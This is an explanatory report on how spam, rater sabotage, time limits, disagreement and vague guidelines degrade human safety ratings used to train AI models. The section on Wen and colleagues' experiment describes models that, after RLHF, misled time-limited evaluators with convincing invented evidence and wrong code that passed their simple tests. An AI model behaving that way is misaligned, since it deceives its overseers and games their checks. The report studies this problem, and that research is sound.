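If spammers often get paid and careful workers sometimes don't, the careful workers have less reason to stay careful and may leave. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, current and former Outlier contractors complained of pay cuts, long unpaid preparation for new projects and a shortage of work, and said that people were increasingly quitting. A vendor that loses experienced raters has to recruit replacements, and doing so quickly gives spammers another chance to get in.

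Bonuses can encourage account sharing, which Outlier forbids. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for the research group DiPLab, told Reuters that workers described bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. One person working all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task. Two people taking turns on one account could meet the target more easily.

Similar pressures exist at other vendors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, published in October 2026, describes a freelancer on a project for a leading AI lab where the client cut the time allowed per task while the workforce tripled. The article also describes applicants on Reddit looking for ways past the automated interview at Mercor, which says it accepts only 1% to 2% of candidates. Asking for advice isn't cheating, and many who replied had failed to get work themselves. But a vendor that gives thousands of applicants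 the same test has to expect some to share the questions and answers. A high score then shows only that the applicant had seen the answers, and everyone who studied the same wrong answer will make the same mistake.

### Random and spiteful rating

A person can also pass every identity check and then do the job badly on purpose. The contractor who told Cox about choosing responses at random or picking the worst one had trained models for several AI companies. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which gives more of the interview, reports that the contractor felt guilty about working on AI and wasn't sure the bad ratings made much difference with "hundreds of other people" also rating, but still felt they were being paid to make AI worse.

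Cox describes this as an attempt to sabotage the models. The account is unverified and comes from one anonymous person, who sounds more like someone who resents the job and no longer cares about it. Nothing in the account suggests a plan to produce a particular failure.

The contractor's reassurance about the hundreds of other raters holds only if some of them rate the same pairs as the spiteful rater. The following figures assume that each pair has a clearly better response and that honest raters independently recognize it 90% of the time. The spiteful rater recognizes it just as often but marks the other response.

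| | Label is right if nobody else rates the pair | Label is right if two honest raters also vote | Agreement with an honest rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest rater | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Random rater | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Spiteful rater | 10% | 83% | 18% |

When three people rate the same pair, two honest raters can outvote a careless one and prevent most of the damage, but this is impossible if each pair has only one rater, however many people work on the project. Even then, the effect on the whole batch may be small. If one rater in 20 deliberately gives wrong labels and everyone does the same amount of work, the share of correct labels falls from 90% to 86%.

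Spite does more harm than indifference because its errors consistently favor the worse response. On a pair in which one response explains how to make a poison, a random rater picks that response half the time, and a spiteful one picks it nearly every time. Spite is also easier to detect if several people rate the same pairs. If a rater agrees with honest colleagues on 18% of pairs, well below the 50% that guessing would produce, the buyer can tell that the rater understood the task and did the opposite. The contractor who spoke to Cox switched between random and spiteful rating. If half of the ratings were random and half were spiteful, agreement with an honest rater would be about 34%, still suspiciously low.

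Lazy raters assigning harm labels can press "safe" every time instead of clicking at random. If 5% of the responses in a batch are harmful, such a rater agrees with a perfect one on 95% of items but misses every harmful response. Kappa between the two is zero, so calculating it for each rater would expose the habit.

### What a buyer would notice

Gibberish is the least dangerous kind of bad work because anyone who opens the record can see it. If a buyer finds some in a delivery, the vendor's reviewers didn't look at those records, and the buyer should worry about less obvious errors that the reviewers also missed.

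Random labels are hard to find because each one looks normal. If a rater marks one refusal as better than another, a reviewer can usually think of a reason. Someone can detect the problem only by comparing many of the rater's choices with other people's, or by showing the rater the same pair twice and getting different answers. Buyers can't do either if the vendor removes rater IDs from the records.

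Fluent answers from unqualified people are the hardest to catch. For example, a user might ask how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day. One response states a limit that is too high in calm, professional prose, while the other gives the correct limit but is clumsily written. A doctor would choose the second. An unqualified person using a doctor's account may well choose the first and add a plausible reason, and a reviewer without medical training is likely to approve it.

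Other unqualified raters tend to be fooled by the same confident tone, so this error is systematic. They will agree with each other, and a real doctor in the group may look like the unreliable one. The Bulba case is worrying more for this reason than for the gibberish. If Inc.'s sources are right that nobody verified degrees, some of the incorrect answers would have looked like expert work to non-experts.

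### Disputes about what was delivered

Buyers rarely complain about a vendor in public, so outsiders have to guess the quality of its data from what buyers do. Verdict, citing Reuters, reports that Google, Scale's largest client, accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had allocated $200 million for human-annotated data in 2025. Google's plan to spend more suggests it hadn't found its deliveries full of spam, but it may have missed the spam or thought the alternatives were no better. In June 2025, after its competitor Meta bought 49% of Scale, Google planned to leave. The timing suggests that Meta's stake was the reason, so the departure isn't good evidence of poor data.

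In August 2025, TechCrunch reported that researchers in Meta's AI group considered Scale's data low quality and preferred to work with its competitors Surge and Mercor. A Meta spokesperson disputed that there were quality problems. Both sides had reasons to be biased, since Meta had just invested about $14 billion in Scale, and researchers who are used to one vendor may judge another harshly. But the researchers were in a much better position to judge than most critics because they could see the data that arrived. Their complaint also differs from the one about Bulba, because data can be free of spam and still be too simple to improve an advanced model. In that case, the researchers and the spokesperson could both be right by their own standards.

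## What does time pressure do to safety ratings?

Short time limits probably cause raters to miss harmful content, especially when it appears late in a long response or takes research to recognize. Workers' accounts and leaked guidelines are good evidence that some raters get a few minutes for tasks that need far longer. It is much less clear how many wrong labels this causes, because outsiders can't compare the hurried ratings with correct ones.

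### Complaints since 2023

In May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google products for the vendor Appen, warned Congress in a letter that the pace of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), written for Bloomberg that July, described the letter and also drew on six current contractors and on internal documents showing deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer.

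In September, Stackhouse (2023) said in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* that raters often had two or three minutes for tasks that took ten minutes to verify, and that an automated system could lock slow raters out of paid work for days or weeks. They could hand back a task that allowed too little time, but handing back too many could also get them locked out. Google disputed that AI flagged workers for exceeding time targets, so the short deadlines are better established than how Appen enforced them. The same month, lawmakers told AI companies in a letter (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2023) that workers had to screen out dangerous answers but might have little time to assess them.

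By 2025 the complaints centered on GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned vendor whose raters work on Google's Gemini. In May, Fraizer's *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025) reported that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to be 97% accurate but had forbidden them to ask each other too many questions. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* summarizes a September 2025 Guardian investigation in which one rater described pressure to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reported that more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products had lost their jobs the month before, which workers alleged was part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions.

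Later that September, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 U.S. data workers at 28 vendors. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of those (over a third of all respondents) felt the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey spread through social media and worker networks, so it probably attracted people with complaints, and it measured opinions about accuracy rather than accuracy itself. But people on different projects described similar limits. One person who worked on Google projects through a GlobalLogic subcontractor checked facts all day with five minutes per task. A former Outlier worker described projects with a five-minute average where some responses were as long as an essay.

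Data workers outside Google's suppliers also face time pressure. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *How is data work for AI counted* describes average handling time as one of the most widely used metrics in data work, and the freelancer in Bianet's article faced shrinking time limits.

Vendors have an ordinary reason to set a time target, since workers paid by the hour can stall. A target for the average time also leaves room for difficult tasks. If the target is five minutes, a rater who finishes nine easy tasks in four minutes each has 14 minutes left for the tenth. The rater loses that extra time if the vendor applies the target to each task separately. A rater at the vendor Telus said that if a five-minute review took ten minutes, the pay covered only five. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, taking the extra time would cut the rater's earnings on that task to $7.50 an hour.

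Some deadlines apply directly to safety data. The former Outlier worker also described a two-hour limit on adversarial probing, and anyone who hadn't made the model misbehave by then earned nothing. A worker with ten minutes left has a strong reason to use a well-known trick or submit a borderline response as a success.

### How a short limit changes a label

Suppose a user asks how to keep a family warm during a winter power cut. Response A has 1,000 words under tidy headings. Its advice on clothing, drafts and frozen pipes is correct, but around word 800 it says a charcoal grill is safe to use indoors with a window slightly open. This could kill someone, because burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide. Response B has 240 words and covers less, but it warns against burning charcoal indoors. A buyer who cares about safety wants raters to choose B.

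The rater has three minutes and reads about 240 words a minute. Reading B takes one minute, which leaves time for only the first 480 words of A. The charcoal advice comes more than 300 words after that, so the rater can only skim it, and the mention of an open window makes it look responsible at a glance.

When time is short, raters usually skip outside checking first, because a single search can use up a third of their time. Google's 2023 guidelines already required little checking. Alba reports that they told raters to look for misleading content using "current knowledge or quick web search" and that a rigorous fact check was unnecessary when judging helpfulness.

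A rater who can't check the claims has to rely on what is immediately visible, and A is longer, better organized and more confident. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, flattering or wordy. The rater marks A as better and can honestly explain that it covers more. A reviewer who also has three minutes will probably stop reading at about the same place.

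Adding raters may make things worse. The figures below are invented and assume that three raters work independently.

| | Enough time | Three minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rater notices the charcoal advice | 80% | 30% |
| At least two of three notice it | 90% | 22% |
| At least one of three notices it | 99% | 66% |

A majority vote is more accurate than a single rater only when each rater is more likely than not to be right. If a company must keep the short time limit, it would do better to order a slower check whenever even one rater objects.

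Hurried raters can also raise false alarms. Someone who scans for alarming words might flag B because it mentions a deadly gas, and mistakes like this lead to over-refusal. Raters are likely to lean toward whichever error their vendor punishes less. Three minutes is plenty for a short response that contains an open threat, so a longer limit would probably change little there.

Raters who run short of time sometimes hand a task back instead of guessing. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than 60% said they skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Handing a task back protects the data if it then goes to someone with more time. If it returns to a queue with the same limit, it may circulate until it reaches a rater who is willing to guess. And if Stackhouse is right about the lockouts, a rater who has already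 handed back several tasks may be afraid to hand back another.

### Tasks outside a rater's expertise

In December 2024, Google reportedly also stopped letting raters skip prompts for lack of expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance for GlobalLogic. The old guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or math. The new ones told them to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

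One contractor objected that the point of skipping was to give the task to "someone better". A Google spokesperson said the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood, such as formatting.

That is reasonable if Google records formatting and correctness separately. But a basic preference pair records only one judgment, so a rater who understands only the layout may choose the better-looking answer, as in the painkiller example. The note helps only if someone reads it and removes the pair or sends it to an expert.

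A short time limit makes a rater's lack of expertise a bigger problem. A pharmacist may recognize a wrong dose in seconds, but other raters have to look it up, and the limit discourages that. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini instead of researching it. Google's own model may therefore have influenced ratings of Google's models.

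### An experiment with time limits

Wen and colleagues tested how well people judge a model's answers under a time limit, before and after the model is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses people are likely to approve.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the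 model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model built from judgments on the same kind of task and the other using a reward model built from general chatbot preferences.

| | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Incorrect answers approved, before and after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
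| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made people considerably worse at judging their output. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. They kept trying, using the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after RLHF and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs in the programming task.

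RLHF also made the answers more persuasive. Before it, the reading model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when defending a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. The programming model's incorrect programs became harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators had time to write.

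The time limits were the same before and after RLHF, so the increases in the table show the effect of the training. To measure the effect of the limit, the researchers would have needed another group with more time. Error rates before RLHF were above 40% on a choice between two answers, which suggests that three minutes was too short for the reading task, since people without a time limit had established the correct answers. But those people worked in groups of three to five whose answers were combined, and they had no model arguing for the wrong answer, so it isn't clear how much the extra time helped them.

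More time might not solve the problem. The people whose judgments trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and a model trained on their feedback still learned to mislead. They may have missed some errors, or the reward model may have learned their preferences imperfectly.

The evaluators judged correctness, so the experiment doesn't measure how a time limit affects harm labels. It is most relevant to responses like the power-cut advice, which is dangerous because of a false claim that raters would have to check, and less relevant to slurs or threats, which raters can often recognize without research. The models were also small, even for 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

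A buyer could test the effect on its own data by randomly giving raters three minutes, ten minutes or no limit to rate the same responses. If some responses had a dangerous error near the beginning and others had one near the end, the buyer would also learn whether raters were running out of time before they reached the later errors.

### Google's reply

Google has repeatedly replied that the ratings help measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", as it said in a 2025 statement quoted by Tangermann. If so, a hurried rater who preferred the charcoal advice would not be training Gemini to repeat it.

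The word "directly" could mean several things here. In 2023 Google also told Alba that raters used a sliding scale "to get more precise feedback to improve these models". The two statements are compatible if engineers study the ratings and then decide what to change. They might also be compatible if the ratings train a reward model that is then used to train the main model, depending on whether Google would call that a direct effect.

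The reply also covers only ratings, but some of the same workers write text, and under a deadline they can introduce errors as easily as they can miss them when rating. Fraizer reports that Ricardo Levario, a former GlobalLogic rater, often rewrote AI responses or drafted detailed instructions used to train Google's products.

Even if Google uses the ratings only for measurement, hurried ratings can lead it to release a worse model. Suppose 2% of an old version's answers contain a dangerous error, and hurried raters notice 60% of these errors because they are fairly obvious. The measured rate is 1.2%. A new version makes dangerous errors in 3% of its answers, but they are subtle and raters notice only 30% of them. Its measured rate is 0.9%, so it looks safer than the old version even though it is more dangerous.

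If raters missed the same share of errors in every version, the comparison would still rank the versions correctly. The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that raters do this. After RLHF, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate.

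## How far do people agree on what is harmful?

People mostly agree about responses that are plainly dangerous or harmless, but often disagree about the cases in between. Time pressure explains only part of the disagreement, since careful raters also disagree with each other, and many give a different answer when they see nearly the same item again. The evidence comes from public datasets and academic studies, so it shows how hard these judgments are but not how well raters agree on any current commercial project.

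### Agreement between raters

Two papers compare different people's judgments of harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged whether models' responses were harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people rated the harm in a prompt on a four-point scale, which the researchers reduced to harmful or not harmful. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, instead compares people with GPT-4o, and *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares five language models with each other.

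| Source | Year | Task | Who is compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* | 2026 | Is the response harmful? | Two people | 92.6% agreement, kappa 0.66 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | 2026 | Is this borderline prompt harmful? | Pairs of people, on 225 prompts | Kappa 0.55 |
| *IndicSafe* | 2026 | Judge harmful instructions | People and GPT-4o | Kappa 0.71 |
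| *IndicSafe* | 2026 | Judge tricky or ambiguous prompts | People and GPT-4o | Kappa 0.56 |
| Oesterling and colleagues | 2026 | Is a response about drugs or weapons safe? | Pairs of language models | 80% to 90% agreement |

The percentages can't be compared with the kappa values, which correct for agreement by chance. In the first row, the same labels give 92.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.66. One person marked 161 responses as harmful and the other marked 103. These counts fit the published statistics if the sample had 1,050 responses, both people marked 93 of them as harmful, and only one person marked another 78. In that case, they agreed on 93% of all responses but only 54% of those that at least one of them marked as harmful.

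The same person saw harm in 68 of those 78 disagreements, which looks more like the two having different thresholds for harm than like occasional mistakes. The paper's automated judge, a language model, flagged 163 responses and matched the first person more closely than the second. A company that checks such a judge against a single human could get a good or a poor result depending on whom it hired.

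The kappa of 0.55 in the second row comes from a set with few easy cases, because the researchers deliberately picked prompts that a strong safety filter had misclassified. It doesn't mean that the raters were worse. Their labels were still useful, since a safety classifier's average F1 score on new data rose from 0.800 to 0.811 when the researchers' labels replaced the original ones on the same prompts. In *IndicSafe*, too, agreement was lower on ambiguous prompts than on openly harmful instructions. Kappa also falls when one label is very common, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentages next to chance-corrected scores.

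Oesterling and colleagues estimate from their last figure that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabeled BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions and answers with harm labels. The estimate also relies on earlier research in which language models disagreed less than people do. It is a rough guess because it extends a result about language models and one category of harm to people and every category.

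A dataset's creators can raise agreement by showing raters a model's opinion. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) report in *PKU-SafeRLHF* that joint labeling by people and AI made their labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails, a sibling project. But in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who saw GPT-4's suggestions moved toward them, so some of the added consistency may come from the model's influence. Ji and colleagues also found that raters varied in which of 19 harm categories they chose. Some categories overlap, such as economic crime and white-collar crime, so two people can agree that an answer is harmful but choose different categories.

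### Agreement with oneself

All of these figures assume that each rater has a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position* by searching two public datasets for individuals who had given similar items different scores. In the first, PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses on a 100-point scale. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the harm in 150 prompts, most of them borderline, from 0 to 100.

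Neither dataset was designed to test consistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to find similar items themselves. They used a small language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, which contains repeated prompts, and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which doesn't. They counted a conflict when one person's scores on two matched items differed by 15 points or more. They chose 15 points because it was about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's own scores, so ordinary variation wouldn't count.

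The median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of the matched pairs they rated, and the median PluriHarms participant on 37%. One person scored "Hello" and the chatbot's polite reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. On a wider set of pairs, a stricter threshold that counted only differences of at least twice a person's own standard deviation reduced the conflict rate from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

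Both medians probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the researchers matched prompts, but people were scoring responses, and it isn't inconsistent to give different responses different scores. The two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 conflicts listed in the main analysis. Those 136 conflicts are also only 20% of the 683 matched pairs, far below the median of 56%. A few people with many consistent pairs could explain the gap, but a separate check on about 44,000 pairs found conflicts in 55%, so the median may come from that larger set.

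The PluriHarms figure rests on seven pairs of prompts. In three pairs, both prompts make the same request in different words, but in the other four, one prompt is more harmful. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. People scored the second prompt 23 points higher on average, as the researchers thought they should. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, more than 100 of the 240 conflicts in PluriHarms are cases where someone correctly scored the more harmful prompt higher.

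The three equivalent pairs give a better estimate. Scores within each pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. The largest gap came from two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0. Even this estimate depends on one researcher's judgment of which prompts were equivalent.

### Does removing inconsistent raters change the labels?

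According to the paper's abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but the detailed results support a smaller effect.

For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency differently. They divided the variation in a person's scores within a theme, such as child harm, by the variation in that person's scores across randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by about 6.6 points.

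The researchers simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters gave a different label than panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Panels from the less consistent half differed on 11. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the prompts, close to the figure in the abstract, but nobody would apply both filters at once. The paper also doesn't report how many labels would differ between two random halves, so some of the 17 differences may be due to chance.

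The measure has another problem, because Li and colleagues wrote PluriHarms to include mild and severe versions of similar requests. Someone who gives every prompt about child harm a high score will look consistent, while someone who scores the mild ones lower may look inconsistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters saw more harm. If so, a company that removed the others would lose some of the raters who best distinguish degrees of harm.

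The study can't establish why people changed their scores. For the 44 PRISM conflicts in which the prompt, response and model were the same, the researchers inferred a cause from the content. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, 14 to judgments made up on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. They acknowledge that someone with no opinion and someone with a very unstable one can produce the same scores. So can someone who isn't paying attention, although the researchers say conflicts persist among people who pass attention checks. Repeating items also doesn't reveal a rater who misreads the instructions the same way every time.

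Still, the core finding, that honest raters also change their answers, is useful to a buyer who repeats items to catch random clicking. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250 to the cost. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits did little to predict which raters would be inconsistent, so a vendor can't solve the problem through recruitment.

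### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons raters disagree about safety. Some make mistakes in the task, some read an unclear rule differently, and some hold different values. A vendor can reduce mistakes through training, and policy staff can rewrite an unclear rule. If people hold different values, someone has to decide whose view the model should follow.

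DICES is the best-known dataset on disagreement about safety. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States to judge a chatbot's final response in each of 350 conversations where another person had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. Every rater judged every conversation, whereas most projects use only three to five raters per conversation. A trust and safety expert also labeled the responses. A second, larger part of the dataset includes raters from India.

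Oesterling and colleagues used each rater's labels to build a simple model of that person's judgments. The model is a list of rules, such as one that labels a response unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject. In tests on other datasets, such lists reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels that language models had given. The researchers then looked for rules that a rater followed and the expert did not.

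Some raters mistakenly called a harmless response unsafe because the user had said something harmful, though the task was to rate only the chatbot. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, or when it asked a friendly question about a harmful topic. The expert accepted both kinds of reply, but the instructions were unclear about whether they were good enough.

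The researchers also found differences between groups. In one conversation, the user argues that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replies kindly and asks whether they have seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

These rules show what a rater reacted to, but the reason is open to interpretation. The Millennials may have cared more about correcting false claims, or they may have understood the instructions differently. The analysis also used all 123 raters, including 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had excluded from their own results for low-quality work, so some of the apparent mistakes may come from people who weren't reading carefully.

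A buyer can get better evidence by changing one thing at a time and asking the same raters again. One prompt that divided people in PluriHarms asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Suppose a chatbot replies with a summary of prevention research and a crisis line number, but names no objects. Suppose also that the guideline prohibits "content that facilitates self-harm", and that six of ten raters call the response safe and four call it unsafe.

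The buyer first replaces the response with a plain refusal and shows it to the four raters who objected. One still answers "unsafe", which suggests that this rater is judging the question instead of the response. Policy staff then add a sentence to the guideline allowing general information about prevention, and the other three raters see the original response again. Two change their label, so the rule was probably unclear to them. The last rater can explain the new rule correctly but gives the same answer a week later, arguing that any discussion of the subject could hurt a vulnerable reader. More training is unlikely to remove this difference in values.

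Asking all four for their reasons at the start would be quicker, but explanations add to the cost, and psychological research has found that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision.

Even the swaps don't completely separate disagreement caused by unclear rules from disagreement caused by different values. The two raters who changed their labels may still think the response is unsafe but be willing to apply the company's rule. Policy staff also chose between values when they added the sentence, which is why Oesterling and colleagues describe the boundary between the two causes as blurry.

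### Does it matter who the raters are?

PluriHarms suggests that hiring a demographically balanced panel would do less to capture differences in how groups see harm than a buyer might expect. Li and colleagues found that raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9% when the analysis also allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. People rated prompts as more harmful when they involved immediate, tangible dangers such as harm to children, and as less harmful when the harm was psychological or social.

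Raters' traits had small but systematic effects on their harm scores. Raters gave higher scores if they had more experience of online abuse or used social media more often, and lower scores if they were male, liberal or more educated. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation in their data was between prompts. They also found that safety models predicted people's scores better when tailored to the individual. People therefore seem to differ in fairly stable ways, and demographic categories are a poor substitute for asking them what they find harmful.

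The choice of statistic also affects which groups appear to agree most. When Aroyo and colleagues used a standard measure of inter-rater reliability, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other racial groups did. When they used the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. A claim that a community is united or divided about safety needs to hold on more than one measure.

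### What a majority vote loses

Researchers differ over whether disagreement is noise to remove or information to keep. Those who would remove it argue that a company must give its model some policy, and that it pays raters to apply the policy rather than vote on it. On this view, each response has a correct label, disagreement comes from errors, and combining several labels removes most of the errors. Even researchers who value disagreement accept part of this argument. Aroyo and colleagues dropped raters who often finished in a fraction of the median time of two minutes, or who gave every conversation the same label.

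A majority vote discards useful information even if disagreement is only noise. A label that won by three votes to two looks the same as one that won by five to nothing, although the first is much more likely to be wrong. The vote also gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones. Statistical models that estimate each rater's reliability can do better but can still fail if most raters share a mistake, such as judging the user's words instead of the chatbot's response.

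DICES argues the opposite, that safety depends on social and cultural context and that a single "true" label hides differences that matter when people use the model. Li and colleagues take the same view, as do other researchers in pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that reflect many people's values instead of a single average. If disagreement shows who is likely to be harmed, a majority vote can remove the information a company needs.

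Suppose a response contains a coded insult that only 10% of raters recognize, all of them from the group it targets. With five randomly chosen raters, a majority will call the response harmful less than 1% of the time. At least one rater will object 41% of the time, but the majority vote discards that objection. A vendor that scores raters by how often they agree with the majority will also mark down the rater who objected.

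Oesterling and colleagues found signs of this in DICES, where most demographic groups had rules that picked out responses the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. The researchers suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that an objection from any of these groups counts.

That would protect people who are outvoted, but their method can only add reasons to call a response unsafe. For instance, college-educated raters objected to a reply in which the chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough, because it could pass for medical advice, while less educated raters accepted it. A company that acted on every group's objections would adopt the strictest view on each topic, and its model would refuse more harmless requests. A panel asked only about harm cannot record the useful answers that some people would lose.

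Another option is to keep the share of votes, as Liu suggested for toxic responses. This shows how much raters disagree but not why. If 40% of raters call a response unsafe, it may offend a minority for good reason, or those raters may have misread the task. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should check whether the answers reflect real opinions before debating how to combine them.

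A buyer can make that check only if the vendor delivers each person's label with a rater ID. The buyer can calculate a majority label from those individual labels. If the vendor delivers only the majority label, the buyer can't tell who objected or whether they would object again.

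## What goes wrong when labelling guidelines are ambiguous?

When a guideline has more than one reasonable reading, even careful raters produce contradictory labels, and the delivered data doesn't show which reading each rater used. Vague instructions can also lead someone to later treat the labels as answers to a question nobody asked the raters. Most of the evidence comes from public datasets and OpenAI's research. Raters on Google projects have also described rules that changed while they worked. Companies rarely publish their current guidelines, so outsiders can't tell how many commercial labels depend on unclear instructions.

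### One request, three readings

Suppose the whole guideline for a batch of preference pairs is "choose the safer response". In one prompt, a user who claims to be a novelist asks for a realistic scene in which a character poisons a town's water supply. Response A is a tense scene that names a real poison but leaves out how to get it, how much to use and how to put it in the water. Response B refuses to write the scene but, in explaining why, identifies the check at a treatment plant that would be easiest to get around.

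One rater takes "safer" to mean containing less information a criminal could use. This rater picks response A, which contains almost none, over response B, which points out a weakness.

Another rater thinks a safe model should refuse to describe a poisoning even when the user calls it fiction, because people use stories to disguise dangerous requests. Only B refuses, so this rater picks B.

One rater judges two responses by how likely each is to lead to actual harm. Most people who ask for a poisoning scene are writing fiction, and neither response would help a poisoner much, so the two seem equally safe. The form has no option for a tie, so the rater picks one at random.

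All three raters have followed the guideline. If a third of the raters read it each way, half of the labels will favor A and half will favor B. Any two raters will agree half the time, the same rate the vendor would see if everyone clicked at random. A majority vote among three raters gives each pair a clean label, but that label depends on who was working that day. Telling raters to be more careful won't help, because they disagree about what the guideline means.

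Adding one sentence to the guidelines, such as "fiction is acceptable if it contains no usable method, and a refusal that reveals one is unsafe", would settle most of the disagreement, but someone first has to notice that the guidelines don't cover these cases.

### Working out which rule a rater used

The lists of rules that Oesterling and colleagues infer from raters' labels can expose such gaps. To build the lists, they had GPT-4o note the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails, then merged these into 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition". Software marks the concepts in each text, about ten on average, and an algorithm picks the concepts or combinations that predict when a rater answers "unsafe". A text that matches no rule on a rater's list counts as safe.

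To test the method, the researchers created two artificial raters by telling GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe for one and drugs as safe for the other. They then compared the two raters' lists of concepts. The concepts found only on the first rater's list all concerned drugs, and those found only on the second's all concerned weapons.

The lists also revealed unplanned differences between the models. On the BeaverTails questions about drugs and weapons, a mention of ways to take drugs was enough to predict an "unsafe" label from Qwen3-4b, a small language model, but for GPT-4o the text also had to mention a substance or death. A policy writer who compared the two lists would know which sentence to clarify.

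Some entries in the lists may be coincidences. On WildGuard, another public safety dataset, a mention of vaccination was enough to predict an "unsafe" label from both models. The few texts about vaccination may have contained misinformation, and the models probably don't treat the topic itself as dangerous. To check for such coincidences, the researchers had GPT-4o edit texts to remove the concepts behind an "unsafe" label. The raters' new labels matched the lists' predictions for most edited texts, although GPT-4o sometimes left the content unchanged and only added a note that it was fictional.

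The items that divided the language models most evenly show how ambiguous the word "unsafe" is. In BeaverTails, one user asks how to make a floor slippery, and the answer suggests water or floor wax. Another asks where to buy a term paper online and gets advice on choosing a reputable company, which helps the user cheat but won't injure anyone. BeaverTails labels both answers safe.

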